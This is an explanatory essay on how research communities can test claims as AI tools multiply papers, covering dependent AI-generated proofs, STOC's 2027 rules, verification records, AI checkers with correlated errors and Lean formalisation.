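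Unchecked results become riskier when they depend on one another. One of the October papers concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if a given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were right would be 0.95³ ≈ 86%. A complete Lean proof removes this worry. Leech and colleagues put the share of results that came with one at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third.

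Conference submissions are rising too. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions, and its list for 2027 shows 1,665. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, both in theoretical computer science, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The organisers blame AI tools for making papers easier to write, although it is unclear from the counts alone how much of the growth those tools caused.

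STOC's programme committee has 99 members. If every paper gets three reviews, 1,665 papers mean about 50 reviews per member, compared with 24 for 800 papers, though outside reviewers do some of them. Few of these papers would overturn anything, but their reviewers are also the people who would have to check a surprising proof.

### Choosing what to test

When many claims compete for the same laboratories, a sensible starting point is to rank them by

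chance that the claim is true × value if it is true ÷ cost of the cheapest decisive check.

The table applies this to three invented claims, with value in arbitrary units and cost in laboratory-weeks.

| Claim | Chance | Value | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature superconductor from an ordinary furnace | 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 11 |
| Slightly better battery material | 30% | 100 | 10 | 3 |
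| Superconductor that needs extreme pressure | 5% | 500 | 100 | 0.25 |

The least plausible claim comes first because it would matter most and three laboratories can test it. If the test needed 90 laboratory-weeks, the claim's score would fall to 1.1 and the battery claim would rank above it. Consistency checks should come before any of this because they take little effort.

A test is also valuable for the harm it prevents. A false result that nobody uses does little damage, but one that ten other papers rely on can invalidate all of them, so mathematicians should check a paper early if others build on it.

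Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose a more detailed score for matching testers to claims. They multiply six factors and divide the product by the cost. The six factors are how well the tester's skills fit, how uncertain the claim is, how much it matters, how little attention it has had, how independent the tester is, and how much a check of that depth would add. They wisely present the score as a starting point for trials, because errors in the seven estimates multiply. If each were off by a factor of two, the score could be off by a factor of 128.

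Their term for neglect corrects a real bias in which results experts check. The best-known result in OpenAI's October release was a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had unpacked this proof, "unlike other recent AI proofs". They had good reason to want to understand it, but it already had a Lean proof with a nine-line statement. That made it one of the papers least likely to be wrong, so results without Lean proofs needed expert checking more.

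When only famous claims get tested, mistakes in obscure ones survive, and researchers learn that they can get a result checked by making it sound sensational. The famous claims also get more tests than they need. Given the laboratory figures above, five independent null results divide the odds that a claim is true by about 2,800. After that, another 25 laboratories would usually do more good by splitting up to test five other claims, unless they have a better instrument or a different method.

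A journal or funder could correct for the extra attention famous claims get by having some claims checked at random. Suppose mathematicians checked 60 of OpenAI's 722 papers, chosen at random, and found no serious mistakes. If 5% of the papers had serious mistakes, the chance of finding none in the sample would be only 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%, so the true rate would probably be below 5%. Readers would then know how far to trust the unchecked papers, though not which of them were wrong.

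### Public records of who checked what

Almost none of the laboratories that made LK-99 checked whether its crystals contained copper. A shared list of completed tests would have made this omission obvious.

Zong and Zhang want such a record for all of research. Each entry would record the exact claim and version that someone checked, and how deeply. Their scale starts at level 0, a note that a paper is relevant to a topic. Higher levels include running the authors' code (level 4), reproducing the result with the same data (level 5) and replicating it with new evidence (level 6). The top level, 7, is successful use by others. Recording the depth of each check would keep fifty people who skimmed a paper from outweighing one who checked the proof line by line.

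Contributors would also have to record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, so that early opinions do not sway later ones.

The main difficulty is getting people to fill in the record. Checking earns little credit, and volunteers tend to choose claims that already interest them, so a purely voluntary record would repeat the bias towards fame. Zong and Zhang propose making checks citable and directing reviewers to neglected claims. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends curated repositories and says departments should reward people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also suggests giving less weight to being first, particularly when AI tools can easily produce the argument.

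A public record could also be flooded with worthless papers, whose authors might treat even an "unverified" entry as a mark of respectability. Zong and Zhang propose admitting papers easily but rationing experts' time, and stating when no qualified person has reviewed a paper. Even an incomplete record would be useful for its null results, which laboratories often leave unpublished.

### Making authors pay more of the cost

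Writing a convincing paper used to take so much work that few people bothered without a serious result. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that AI has weakened this filter without making papers comparably easier to check. A community can keep up only while the effort needed to check each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within its capacity.

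Ma's remedy is a "blueprint", a diagram that accompanies the paper and shows which evidence and assumptions support each claim. The author draws it once so that readers don't each have to reconstruct the argument from prose. If a blueprint took 20 hours to make and saved each careful reader two, it would take ten such readers to save as much time as it took, and many papers never have that many. An AI system could also draw a plausible blueprint for a bad argument, so readers would still have to check that the diagram accurately represented the argument.

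For its 2027 edition, STOC chose requirements that are harder to automate. Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name and in public, and must disclose any substantial use of AI. An author must also appear in a 20–30 minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, 1,665 of which would run for roughly 700 hours.

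These rules suit a conference, where people come to hear authors explain their work, but they are a poor test of whether a theorem is true. A rule that authors must fully understand their papers would have kept out Levent Alpöge's correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

AI companies can afford to do more than individual authors. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from an independent advisory group that OpenAI consults, drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. When nobody yet understands a proof, it recommends that the company that produced it should:

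- search the literature and credit earlier ideas
- have a model rewrite the proof in the usual style
- put it into Lean as far as possible
- deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls
- help pay for people to understand it.

AGMAI also wants companies to disclose how many similar problems their models tried and failed to solve, so that readers can judge how many false proofs to expect. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems before the October release. If it had produced a convincing but wrong proof for only 1% of them, and nobody had caught any before publication, the release would have included 40 wrong proofs, or about one in nine of its 372 problems.

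OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* shows that the company followed some of this advice. It supplied many Lean proofs, gave figures on its attempts, and promised to fund workshops on understanding the results. But it put the papers in its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and, according to Leech and colleagues, released the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

### AI systems as testers

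AI systems can also do some of the checking, as when readers used them to find problems in Alessandro Masullo's draft proof. Even an imperfect checker can save people a lot of work. Suppose that 2% of 722 papers contain a fatal error, and that an AI checker flags 90% of those papers but also 10% of the sound ones. It would flag about 84 papers, of which about 13 would have a fatal error. Experts would have 84 papers to read instead of 722, but the checker would miss one or two flawed papers.

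It is tempting to catch those by running the checker several times. If a checker misses a fifth of all errors, five independent checkers would all miss the same one only

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

of the time, or about once in 3,000. Five copies of one model are not independent, however. If half of its misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, one error in ten will escape no matter how many copies look. OPERA's repeat run had the same weakness, because it used the same faulty timing chain.

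Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were older models answering short questions, so the 60% may not carry over to proofs or laboratory data. But the study shows that agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent checkers.

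The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work, because whatever led it to write a false step may also lead it to accept that step. Zong and Zhang would give less weight to testers who share a model, a laboratory or computer code. A better safeguard is a test that does not depend on the model's own assessment, such as checking a proof in Lean or making a new measurement.

### Checking is getting cheaper too

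Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem, partly because it lets one person produce many more papers, each of which somebody still has to check separately. This argument is good for papers written in prose, but much weaker when a computer can do the checking, as with the Riemann proof.

Translating mathematics into Lean was the slow part until 2026. In May, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September, a group of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By 9 November, the company could do it in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a start-up, then translated the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

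This helps with old claims as well as new ones. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages, which few people could check. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof had been formally verified by 10 November 2026. AI could therefore shrink the backlog of unchecked mathematics, even though it also adds to it.

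Laboratories will gain less from AI. Suppose AI cut the time each laboratory spends on a claim from three weeks to two, but raised the number of surprising claims from nine a year to 90. A field of 300 laboratories that put 30 of them on every claim could then test 13 claims a year, and the share it tested would fall from nearly all to 14%. If it instead started with three laboratories on each claim, it could deal with about 85 false claims a year. Under these assumptions, organising the tests this way would help considerably more than speeding up experiments.
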